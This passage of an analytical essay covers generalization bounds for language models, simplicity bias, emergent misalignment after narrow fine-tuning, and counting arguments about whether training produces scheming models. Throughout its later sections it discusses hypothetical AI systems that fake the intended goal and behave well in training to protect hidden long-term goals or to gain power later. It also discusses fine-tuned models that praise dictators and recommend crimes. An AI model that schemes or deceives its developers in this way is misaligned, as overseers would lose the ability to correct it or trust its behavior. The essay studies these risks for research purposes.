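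- δ is the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the bound fails.
- *n* is the number of independent examples.

File sizes are a convenient way to set the weights. If the file format ensures that no model's file is the beginning of another's, a model with a file of *k* bits can have the weight 2 to the power −*k*. The weights then sum to at most 1, and log(1/*P*(*h*)) equals *k* log 2. For an ordinary compressed file of *C* bits, Wilson uses *C* log 2 + 2 log *C*, where the small second term accounts for stating the file's length. At most 2 to the power *k* models can have files of *k* bits, so a trained model with a short file belongs to a small group that was specified in advance, and the size of the whole class doesn't affect the bound.

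This bound distinguishes Zhang and colleagues' two cases. A network that has fitted 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain those labels, so its file needs at least 166,000 bits. The penalty is √(115,000/100,000), or 107%, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. For true labels, Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters. A penalty of that size limits the description to about 500 bytes by the formula above, so researchers have to alter training considerably to get networks this compressible.

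PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single model to a probability distribution *Q* over models. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior *P* to *Q*, which measures how much they differ, replaces log(1/*P*(*h*)). If many nearby parameter settings work equally well, describing the whole region takes fewer bits than describing one exact point in it.

### From documents to tokens

The countable-hypothesis bound assumes independent samples and a bounded loss, and language modeling satisfies neither assumption. Tokens in a document depend on one another, and the logarithmic loss has no upper limit because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

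Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated whole documents as the independent examples. They mixed each prediction with a small share α of uniform guessing over the *V* tokens of the vocabulary, which kept the loss on any token to at most log(*V*/α). Because there are far fewer documents than tokens, the model's description had to be very short. They therefore started a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from random values that a short seed can reproduce, and let training change it only through a small set of adjustable numbers.

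The resulting bound was 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for uniform guessing. It was the first non-vacuous bound for a language model, but the restricted model performed much worse than an ordinary GPT-2 of the same size. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The bound for the ordinary model was 70.76 bits per token, which is vacuous because it is worse than uniform guessing.

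Martingales made it possible to count tokens instead of documents. Given the text before a token, the difference between the model's loss on that token and its expected loss is zero on average, however strongly the token depends on that text. The running sum of these differences is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game where the stakes may depend on earlier rounds. Azuma's inequality shows that such a sum stays about as close to zero as a sum of independent terms would. This holds for any one model fixed in advance, and the weights *P*(*h*) extend it to the model that training picks.

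In exchange, the theorem limits a different quantity:

$$\frac1D\sum_{k=1}^{D}\mathbb E\big[-\log p_h(X_k\mid x_{<k})\,\big|\,x_{<k}\big]$$

Here *D* is the number of tokens. The contexts, written *x* with the subscript "<*k*", come from the training text, and only the next token is newly sampled. If the training data contain the beginning of an email, the guarantee covers other possible next words after that beginning, but not emails that begin differently.

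*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang et al., 2024) argues that this quantity is still informative. Because text can usually continue in many ways, a model can't do well on fresh tokens by repeating those in its training data. Across GPT-2 models of several sizes, an estimate of the quantity also had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

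With 1.2 trillion tokens, they no longer needed to restrict training. They took Meta's Llama 2 models, rounded every parameter to about 2 bits, and computed bounds of 4.28 bits per token for 7 billion parameters, 4.51 for 13 billion and 6.39 for 70 billion. Uniform guessing gives 14.97 bits per token. The bound gets looser for larger models because the compressed model file grows while the amount of data stays the same. At a fixed number of bits per parameter, ten times as many parameters make the bound's penalty for model size about three times as large.

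Nobody on the project knew which text Meta had used for training. The theorem holds whether or not Llama 2 had seen the text in question, but if it hadn't, that text was an ordinary test set and the penalty for description length was unnecessary.

### A worked bound for a compute-optimal model

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, tightened the token bound by taking into account how much the loss varies. When it varies little, the main penalty is proportional to the complexity *C* itself and not to its square root, which helps because *C* is below 1. For a model with *N* parameters, *D* training tokens and *b* bits per parameter, the bound is

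$$R_{sq}\le\hat R_h+C\log V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+\big(\hat R_q-\hat R_h\big),\qquad C\approx\frac ND\,b\log 2$$

The left side is the expected loss of the rounded ("quantized") and smoothed model on fresh next tokens. The first term on the right is the original model's training loss, Σ measures how much the loss varies, and the last term is how much rounding increases the training loss.

Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per parameter and 1/20 parameter per token. Losses are in nats, so the logarithms are natural. The logarithm of 50,000 is about 11, and *C* is 3 × 0.69/20, which they round up to 1/9.

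| Source of the penalty | Term | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | *C* log *V* | 11/9 ≈ 1.22 |
| Variation of the loss | Σ√*C*, with Σ ≈ 1/10 | 1/30 ≈ 0.03 |
| Smoothing | √(2*C*) | 1.4/3 ≈ 0.47 |
| Rounding the parameters | measured | 0.10 |
| Total | | about 1.8 |

The training loss in this example is about 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most 3.8, compared with 11 for uniform guessing. A loss of 2 corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among about 45. The bound is informative, but the 1.8 nats it allows above the training loss is far more than the real gap. The earlier estimate from storage capacity limits the effect of memorization to about 0.12 nats at this ratio of data to parameters.

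The calculation gives every model with *N* parameters of 3 bits the same description length, so *C* log *V* comes from counting parameters, as in the argument with *M* equal candidates, and doesn't depend on the trained network being especially simple. Counting parameters works here because there are 20 tokens for each one. With 1,875 tokens per parameter, as in the 8-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, the same formula gives about 0.16 nats, most of it from rounding, if rounding still adds 0.1. Modern pretraining uses enough data for the classical approach to give sensible answers.

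Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, after rounding each parameter to 4 bits. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because rounding degraded it too much. As model size increased, the bound fell along with the training loss. The terms for variation and rounding also shrank, but the two largest penalties, for description length and smoothing, did not.

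To argue that those two should shrink as well, they estimated how much information a model takes in during training. In their setup, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits each piece of text in a code based on the current model, and both then train on it. At the end, the receiver has the text and the trained model. The information in the model is the total number of bits sent minus the number needed to send the text using the finished model, which corresponds to the area between the falling loss curve and its final value. For Pythia, this grew only as about the square root of model size, so the information per training token fell. One step in the argument is estimated, not proved, and the resulting bounds were looser than those from counting parameters for the models they tested.

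### Whether the theory has to change

Zhang and colleagues concluded from the random-label experiment that nobody had found a precise formal measure by which such large networks count as simple. In a 2021 update, they proposed that a good measure of generalization must differ between real and randomized data. Wilson replies that compressed size is a precise formal measure of simplicity that passes this test, and that understanding deep learning therefore never required rethinking generalization.

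Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the word "simple" because they know of no theorem that connects generalization to the simplicity of an individual model. Classical theorems connect it to the simplicity of a class of models. Whether a model has a short description also depends on the encoding, and for any model, one can devise an encoding that makes its description short.

The countable-hypothesis bound is compatible with this objection. It holds for any encoding fixed in advance, even one that gives its shortest codes to bizarre functions, because it requires only that few models have short codes. If someone chose the encoding after training, they could give the trained model a one-bit code, and the guarantee would be worthless. So Wilson is right that old theorems can certify large networks, and Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that these theorems do not make simplicity itself a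 reason to expect good predictions. Researchers have found empirically that training tends to produce networks that can be stored in short files, using formats chosen beforehand, but this does not establish that such networks are safe.

Simon and colleagues think the compression view is probably correct in outline, but want to know how architecture, data and training produce the compression. Finzi and colleagues admit the same gap, since they infer low complexity from the loss curve without explaining the curve's shape. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behavior to rigorous worst-case bounds. In learning theory, "worst case" refers to the unknown data distribution. The loss is still an average over examples, so neither approach covers the worst thing a model might do in a single situation.

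Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, propose a possible answer for the missing mechanism. They treat the network's outputs on all training examples as one vector. Training reduces the loss in some directions of this vector's space, which they call the signal channel, but not in the rest, which they call the reservoir. They prove that error left in the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction. Within the signal channel, patterns that many examples share add up steadily, while noise specific to individual batches partly cancels.

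For squared loss, Litman and Guo also prove that the change in test predictions is an exact linear function of the change in training predictions, even when the network's internal features change a lot. But this function depends on the test inputs and the whole course of training, so it describes a completed run and provides no guarantee beforehand. For the logarithmic loss used in language models, the linear relation may hold only up to an error term. Their experiments are small. A training rule derived from the theory brought a two-layer transformer to 95% accuracy on held-out modular arithmetic in 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for a standard method. It also helped a language model with half a billion parameters learn from partly mislabeled preferences. The paper provides an explanation and a training method, but no bound for frontier models.

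### What the bounds cannot give a safety case

A vacuous bound is not evidence that a model will fail. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, the classical theorems describe when a guarantee exists for every possible distribution, and a model without one may still do well on the data it encounters. Anyone who argues for risk from the failure of capacity bounds therefore needs another reason to expect bad generalization.

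The non-vacuous bounds give only limited support to the opposite argument. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It could use Finzi and colleagues' bound to support the claim that average next-token loss is not much higher than in training. In their worked example, smoothing caps the loss on any one token at about 13 nats, and the bound allows average loss to exceed training loss by 1.8 nats. A model would use up that gap if it did as badly as possible on one token in six and matched its training loss on the rest, so the bound alone does not rule out such a model.

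Even a much tighter bound would miss rare harmful acts, because they barely change an average. In the earlier example, an extra loss of 10 nats at one position in a million raised the average by only 0.00001 nats. At 3 bits per parameter, reducing the description-length term alone to that size would take about 2.25 million training tokens per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters would need 18,000 trillion tokens, 1,200 times the 15 trillion mentioned earlier.

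One could instead bound the rate of harmful acts directly by setting the loss to 1 for any task that includes such an act and 0 otherwise. At 3 bits per parameter, the same model has a description of 24 billion bits, so the penalty drops below 100% only after about 8 billion independent, labeled tasks. For fine-tuning, the prior can take the pretrained model as given, so only the bits that describe the change count toward the penalty. If the change fits into one megabyte, the penalty drops below 100% after about 2.8 million tasks, but reducing it to one percentage point takes 28 billion. Fresh tests of a finished model need far fewer tasks, because nobody used the test data to choose the model and so no description penalty applies.

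Later training stages further weaken the link between these bounds and deployed systems. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues found looser bounds for the chat versions of Llama 2 than for the base models, because tuning for dialogue makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. A bound on how well a chat model predicts ordinary text does not measure whether it behaves well.

Finzi and colleagues' theorem covers only fresh next tokens after passages from the training text, and more data from the same source would not remove this restriction to fixed contexts. An agent reads new messages and tool results, and each token it writes becomes part of the context for the next. After a few hundred tokens, it is almost certainly in a context that never occurred in training, where the theorem does not bound its loss.

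## Preference for simple solutions and the case for inner optimizers

One safety argument rests on two claims: when several solutions fit the data equally well, training tends to find a simple one, and inner optimizers, which search for ways to reach a goal, are simple solutions to a wide range of tasks. If both are true, larger models are likely to have goals, and perhaps not the ones their developers intended.

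### Hubinger's argument from double descent

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), in *Inductive biases stick around*, wanted to dispel what he considered a myth, that simplicity stops mattering as models become more powerful. The myth has some basis in Bayesian statistics, where enough data outweigh almost any prior assumption. Hubinger thought double descent showed why this doesn't carry over to large networks:

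1. Among models that fit a given dataset perfectly, larger ones predict new data better.
2. All of these models have zero training error, so the improvement must come from the inductive bias of training.
3. That bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, so the larger models must be simpler.
4. Inner optimizers are simple, compressed policies, so training should continue to favor them as models grow.

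A route-finding task shows how search can compress a policy. Suppose a model has to name the next town on the shortest route from any of 100 towns to any other. A table of answers has 9,900 entries of 7 bits each, or about 69,000 bits. The model could instead store a map and search it for the route. If the map has 300 roads, each stored as two ends and a length in 24 bits, and the search routine takes perhaps 2,000 bits, the total is about 9,200 bits.

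Hubinger suspected that the larger of two networks would have lower "essential complexity" if one could leave out the noise in the weights, but he gave no way of measuring this. He didn't claim that the larger network has a shorter exact description. Its exact description is probably longer, because weights contain a lot of noise.

Some versions of the argument extend to scheming. If the right goal is complicated, a program that has a simple wrong goal and pretends to have the right one might be shorter than a program that actually has the right goal.

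### Pretraining without a perfect fit

Rohin Shah, whose question had prompted the post, replied that double descent is real in some situations but that the evidence didn't show it in most realistic ones. Hubinger had inferred from double descent that larger models are simpler. Shah was confident that they are more complex, so he concluded that something odd was going on with double descent.

Another commenter, samsamoa, objected that developers use early stopping in all realistic settings, and that it makes double descent disappear. Hubinger agreed that early stopping would remove the peak, but still drew the broader lesson that larger models have better inductive biases. Samsamoa replied that the ability to fit more and the better bias probably both improve performance smoothly at every size, with no sharp change from one to the other. The later theorem on ridge regression fits this view.

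The more serious problem is that frontier pretraining never reaches a perfect fit. Hubinger restricted his conclusion to models with zero training error and said that larger models can be more complex before they reach that point. Shah expected powerful systems to be "severely underparameterized", meaning they would have far more data than they could fit. He was right about today's pretraining, which uses 20 or more tokens per parameter. The claim that larger models must be simpler therefore doesn't apply to today's pretraining.

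Inductive bias still matters there. Shah pointed out that its influence shrinks as data increase with model size fixed, and grows as model size increases with data fixed. Compute-optimal training increases both together, so neither effect is clearly larger. Several solutions may still fit the data equally well, which *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) calls underspecification.

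So the case for inner optimizers doesn't have to rely on double descent. Shah thought it shouldn't, and gave humans as an example. In his view, people are underparameterized too, yet they search for ways to reach goals. Without double descent, however, anyone making the case has to show directly that training favors simple solutions and that optimizers are simple in the relevant sense.

### Smooth, short, fast to run or quick to learn

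John Maxwell, also replying to Hubinger, suggested avoiding the word "simple" because people in machine learning use it for at least two properties. A function may be smooth, so that small changes in the input make small changes in the output, or it may have a short description. A tall square wave has a short description but jumps abruptly, while a long path of small random steps has no large jumps but takes many bits to describe. Penalizing large weights only makes a model smoother, and rounding the weights only shortens its description.

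Hubinger's case for optimizers relies on their having short descriptions. If training actually favors smooth functions, Maxwell saw no clear reason to expect it to find optimizers. He added that even a preference for compressible functions wouldn't be enough, because the compressible functions that training finds might not include optimizers.

In the route-finding task, a preference for fast programs would favor the table, even though the search is the shorter program. The table needs one look-up per question, while the search may have to examine most of the 300 roads.

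Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested a precise version of the preference for short descriptions. In their theory, a learner with *N* training examples picks the rule *p* that minimizes

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example. The shortcut wins with fewer than 10,000 examples, and the intended rule wins with more.

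In one setting, networks learned to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. The digit's color also predicted the answer, though less reliably than its shape, and networks switched from color to shape once they had enough examples. In a second setting, the images carried watermarks that gave extra information about the answer but were hard to learn because there were many patterns. Networks with a moderate amount of data relied on shape, and networks with more data used the watermarks instead. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

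These results support a preference for simplicity and show that more data can lead a network away from the intended feature as well as towards it. But Marty and colleagues measured description length by adding up the extra loss that a network incurs while it learns a feature, so "simple" here means quick to learn. The experiments don't show that networks prefer short programs in Hubinger's sense. Simplicity as measured here also depends on what the network has already learned, and the paper suggests that pretraining makes otherwise complex solutions simpler.

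Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use yet another sense, in which a solution is simple if it lies in a broad basin, a region where many nearby parameter settings work almost as well. They draw on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models such as neural networks. If Δℓ is the extra loss of the simple solution and Δλ is its advantage on the theory's measure of complexity, a Bayesian learner with *n* examples prefers the simple solution as long as approximately

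$$\frac{n}{\log n}<\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}$$

With an extra loss of 0.001 and an advantage of 10, the simple solution is favored up to about 117,000 examples. Training may therefore produce something simpler than the intended behavior, even when the intended behavior is the single best solution on the training set. But the theorem describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent. The paper cites one experiment in which small transformers moved, as the theory suggests, from a simple solution that generalized to a complex one that memorized the data.

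### Search inside a network

A later comment on *Inductive biases stick around* questions whether optimizers are simple for a neural network. A search program is short because it repeats the same few instructions many times. But a basic network uses each weight only once per input, so every repetition needs its own weights. If the route search takes 20 rounds and each round needs its own copy of the map and the routine, the total is 184,000 bits, more than twice the size of the table.

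A file compressor could store 20 identical copies as one, but training has no direct way to make the copies identical. It adjusts each weight separately, so every part of the network would have to learn the same search step independently. Transformers apply the same weights to every token, but in parallel, without feeding the result of one application into the next. The comment names recurrent networks, which do feed their results back, as the exception.

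This objection is weaker for reasoning models, which write long chains of text before they answer. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, and the same weights are used at every step. A model can propose a route, check it, and write down a better one. It can repeat this 20 times with only one copy of the routine in its weights. Ordinary language models could already do this to some extent, but reinforcement learning on hard problems rewards it directly.

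A reasoning model that looks for a proof or a bug is, in a modest sense, already searching for a way to reach a goal. But the goal usually comes from the prompt and changes with the next one. The safety argument depends on the model having its own goal that persists across tasks, and being able to search doesn't imply that it has one. Some of the search takes place in text that developers can read, although the text may leave out part of what drives the model's choices.

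### Whether the intended goal is simple

In the route-finding task, the search saves about 60,000 bits whether it minimizes distance or travel time. If all roads in the training data have the same speed limit, both goals give the same answers, and changing from one to the other takes only a few bits. A preference for short descriptions is therefore strong evidence for search here, but only weak evidence for which goal the search has.

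*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that a preference for simple predictions extends to goals. Training may favor simple patterns because patterns in the world tend to be simple, so a learner biased toward them predicts better. This explanation applies less readily to goals, because goals don't describe the world. If training favored simple goals too, it would be like a person who believes there are no moral facts but still prefers a simpler morality, out of a habit that works well in science.

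The goal that developers specify may also be simple. Carlsmith gives the example of getting gold coins within one training episode, which is far simpler than acting according to human values. In other work, Hubinger and co-authors suggested that minimizing prediction error on the next token is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, which is partly why Hubinger was relatively optimistic about avoiding scheming in pretraining. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are more pessimistic about human values, which may require many special rules and fine distinctions, while a rule of thumb that works on most training examples could be much simpler.

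Those who think deception is unlikely argue that the intended goal has an advantage because the model learns it first. To deceive its developers, a model needs a goal that extends beyond the current training episode, an understanding of what they want, and the knowledge that it is in training. Pretraining teaches it what following instructions and respecting ethical limits mean before it has any strong goals. Fine-tuning then only has to connect its behavior to these concepts, which requires a smaller change than building a separate goal and a reason to hide it.

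The optimists also point out that gradient descent improves a model in small, local steps. A slightly longer-term goal doesn't yet make deception worthwhile, and it may reduce the model's reward now. Training should therefore discourage long-term goals before they become dangerous.

This argument works best if the training examples include cases where the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behavior, because otherwise gradient descent has nothing to correct. Pretraining also teaches the model about liars, criminals and ambitious schemers, so it already has the concepts for goals other than the intended one. Networks can also abandon the solution they learn first, as when the networks trained on watermarked digits stopped relying on shape and used the watermarks instead. The assumption about short-term goals was more plausible when fine-tuning consisted mostly of single answers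 than it is now that developers train agents on long tasks.

### Fine-tuning on narrow bad behavior

Fine-tuning lets researchers observe which of two solutions training picks when both fit the data. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior begins to misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarizes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes. It gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions the researchers had selected, and in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

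The training data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "cause harm". Fine-tuning moved the model partly towards the broad rule, although most of its answers to other questions remained normal.

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Soligo and colleagues (2026) then compared the broad solution with a narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found the broad solution much easier to reach, judging by efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the parameters achieves a low training loss, and stable if small disturbances to the parameters do little damage.

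In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for narrow solutions by varying how the learning rate changes during training. They trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using 29 different schedules. No run achieved a similar or lower training loss while behaving better on other questions. The search was fairly weak because every run started from the same model and minimized the same loss, with no direct incentive to stay narrow.

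Nadaf investigated why the broad solution is so accessible, using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model identical responses with the speaker described as either dangerously reckless or careful. The difference in the model's internal activations defined a small "persona subspace", much of which was the same for four unrelated subjects. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the persona subspace to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

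This suggests that fine-tuning used something the model already contained. But removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that training would otherwise have found the narrow rule. The curvature of the loss also counts against flatness as the explanation. The loss curved about seven times as sharply in the parameter directions that Nadaf linked to the persona as in random directions, and none of the persona directions was flat. In Nadaf's runs on code, the security-course version produced at least as many misaligned answers as the insecure one, contrary to the original result.

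### How broad the effect is

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that models learn a general rule to cause harm. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they recorded how each model represented the fine-tuning prompts and 822 test prompts. Test prompts closer to the center of the fine-tuning prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. It was only −0.07 for the original models, so the test prompts alone don't explain the pattern.

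Format mattered as much as content. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice without changing the meaning, which cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. They also tested whether different kinds of harmful training change a model in a common direction. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, while those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice even made it more misaligned.

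The effect is also less universal than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared training on insecure and secure code, using 240 prompts. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of twelve open models with up to 671 billion parameters, only two showed it with both random seeds. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the effect. A simplicity argument might explain this, but so might other differences between large and small models, such as how well aligned they were at the start.

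The models that did become misaligned learned the narrow task first. At the last checkpoint before broad misbehavior appeared, they had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. In five of seven cases, stopping training early avoided the misbehavior while keeping at least 90% of task performance. If "simple" means quick to learn, the narrow rule was simpler here, and the models learned the broad one only after further training on data they had almost mastered. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models become broadly misaligned simply because the broad rule is easier to learn.

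Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the apparent recovery was an effect of response length. When the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behavior separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate could have very different profiles, so similar rates don't show that models learned the same broad rule. They write that the reason narrow training has broad effects at all "remains contested".

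### Simplicity after pretraining

The best-supported part of the simplicity intuition is that, among the solutions that fit the training data, training tends to find those that are easy to learn from the model's starting point. A newly initialized image classifier may learn to rely on color. Pretraining has already given a language model many ways of speaking and acting, so adopting a reckless persona may take less change than learning an exception that applies only to medical questions.

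For the same reason, simplicity doesn't determine which goal a model will acquire. Pretraining also provides examples of honest experts and conscientious assistants, and fine-tuning can draw on them just as easily. In the original experiment, almost the same code had very different effects depending on the purpose given in the prompt. A ranking of goals by simplicity would therefore have to account for the pretraining data and how developers present each example. Nobody appears to have produced such a ranking for a frontier model, and without one the preference for simple solutions is compatible with both the pessimistic and the optimistic argument.

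The fine-tuning experiments also score single answers to questions. A model that recommends a crime to someone who says they are bored may have picked up a manner of speaking, and the answer doesn't show that it is looking for ways to reach a goal. Showing that would require tasks in which the model has to choose new means when the old ones stop working, and the same goal would have to explain its choices each time.

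## Counting arguments for scheming and the comparison with overfitting

Without a ranking of goals by simplicity, one can try to count them. Very many goals would give a capable model a reason to behave well in training, but developers would want only a few of them. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming bases an argument on this imbalance. Critics replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always overfit.

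### The strict version and the hazy version

In Carlsmith's example in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the final properties of the model*, developers reward a model for getting gold coins within one training episode. A model would do well if it wanted those coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. Each of these goals is fairly specific. A schemer would also do well, because it would collect coins to stop training from changing its real goal. That goal could be almost anything that extends beyond the episode, such as making paperclips or staples for all time. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers do well in training, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. The argument assumes that the model can have long-term goals and that doing well in training protects them.

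What Carlsmith calls the "strict counting argument" goes directly from the number of possible schemers to the probability of scheming. He doesn't rely on it, because it treats training as a random draw in which every model is equally likely. By analogy, if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, that ratio is a poor guide to where he ate.

Counting arguments also leave out how strongly training selects. People can build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't a car. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If one step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates, 100 steps would cancel that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million. But these steps can remove schemers only if schemers earn less reward or training's inductive bias disfavors them, and schemers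 that behave exactly like honest models in training earn the same reward.

Carlsmith is more convinced by the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids them. Carlsmith admits that this is informal and unprincipled. The number of goals that could lead to scheming still matters, because it makes scheming more plausible than, say, a model behaving well so that the lab's staff will get raises. *Scheming AIs* estimates about a 25% chance that a goal-directed model somewhat above human level, which understands its own situation, would perform well in training partly as a strategy for gaining power later. The estimate assumes standard pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback on long, varied real-world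 tasks.

### Belrose and Pope's comparison

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their main objection has four steps:

1. The counting argument starts from the premise that most of the possible models that do well in training are schemers, and infers that training will probably produce one.
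2. Most functions that fit a training set fail on new data, so the same inference implies that training will probably produce a network that overfits.
3. In practice, trained networks usually do well on new data.
4. The inference is therefore unsound, and it gives no reason to expect schemers.

They support the second step with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. About 10 to the power of 430 million functions fit the 992 training answers, and on average they answer a new problem correctly one time in 19,999. The trained network still generalized to new problems. By the same counting argument, wider networks should do worse because they can represent more bad functions, but they usually do better.

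Language models overfit when developers train them on a small dataset too many times, but they still predict new text far better than a random function that fits the training data would. The objection to the counting argument therefore holds.

Belrose and Pope also apply the overfitting comparison to the hazy version of the counting argument. There are also many ways to overfit and still do well in training, but anyone who gave overfitting substantial weight for that reason would have been wrong.

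### The principle of indifference

According to Belrose and Pope, both counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favor any. The principle works for coins and dice because people design them to make each side equally likely. It fails even for a die if the outcomes are the angles at which it could land, because dice almost never land on a corner. And if the outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a probability of one half.

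A count of possible goals has no bearing on training until someone specifies how training picks among them. Bertrand's paradox illustrates this with geometry. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, gives the three standard answers. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if its midpoint is chosen at random along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen at random from inside the circle. Each method treats a different set of outcomes as equally likely, so the problem has no single answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn.

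The counting argument could be rescued by restricting the principle, which the philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying only to whatever explains the other variables. If a model's goal explains its behavior, one could then count goals but not behaviors, and the comparison with overfitting would no longer hold. Belrose and Pope reply that "goal" is only a convenient description of patterns in behavior. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans, it would find some that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the room forever instead of operating. But it would have no reason to blackmail the hospital into canceling surgery, although that would also prevent lawsuits.

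Carlsmith thinks explicit goals do explain some behavior. For example, someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to be there and have worked out that a flight will get them there. Carlsmith agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis for a model that has goals only in a loose sense.

### Functions on three bits

A small example shows the effect of weighting the functions we count. Each input has three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, so there are eight possible inputs, and the true rule is "output *a*". The training set contains the six inputs where *b* and *c* are not both 1, which leaves 011 and 111 held out.

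There are 256 functions from three bits to one, and four of them fit all six training examples. We can weight each function by taking its shortest formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not", and halving the weight each time a variable appears in that formula.

| Function | Output for 011 | Output for 111 | Mentions | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 65% |
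| *a* or (*b* and *c*) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 16% |
| *a* and not (*b* and *c*) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1/8 | 16% |
| *a*, reversed if *b* and *c* are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1/64 | 2% |

If all four functions are equally likely, the true rule has a 25% probability, and expected accuracy on the held-out inputs is 50%, which is no better than guessing. With the weights, the true rule has a 65% probability, and expected accuracy is 82%. The data and the set of functions are the same in both cases.

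The weights help only because the true rule is simple. If it had been "*a* or (*b* and *c*)", which gives the same six training examples, the weights would have lowered its probability from 25% to 16%, and expected accuracy would have been 50% with or without them.

Belrose and Pope also parody simplicity arguments. They say an overfitting network could output a constant on all new inputs, which is simpler than behaving sensibly, so a preference for simplicity should also lead to overfitting. But a network that behaves one way on the training data and is constant elsewhere has to encode where the training data end. In the table, the third function outputs 0 on both new inputs, yet it needs three mentions where the true rule needs one. Carlsmith made the same objection in general terms.

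Real networks have a bias of this kind before any training. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes experiments on small networks with seven input bits and random parameters. The probability that a network computed a particular function was related to the size of the smallest Boolean expression for that function.

### Counting programs instead of functions

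Evan Hubinger, whose argument from double descent also relied on simplicity, replied to Belrose and Pope that one should count the algorithms that produce the behavior, and that counting functions is never the right method. Short algorithms then automatically get more weight, because they leave more of a program's bits free to take any value.

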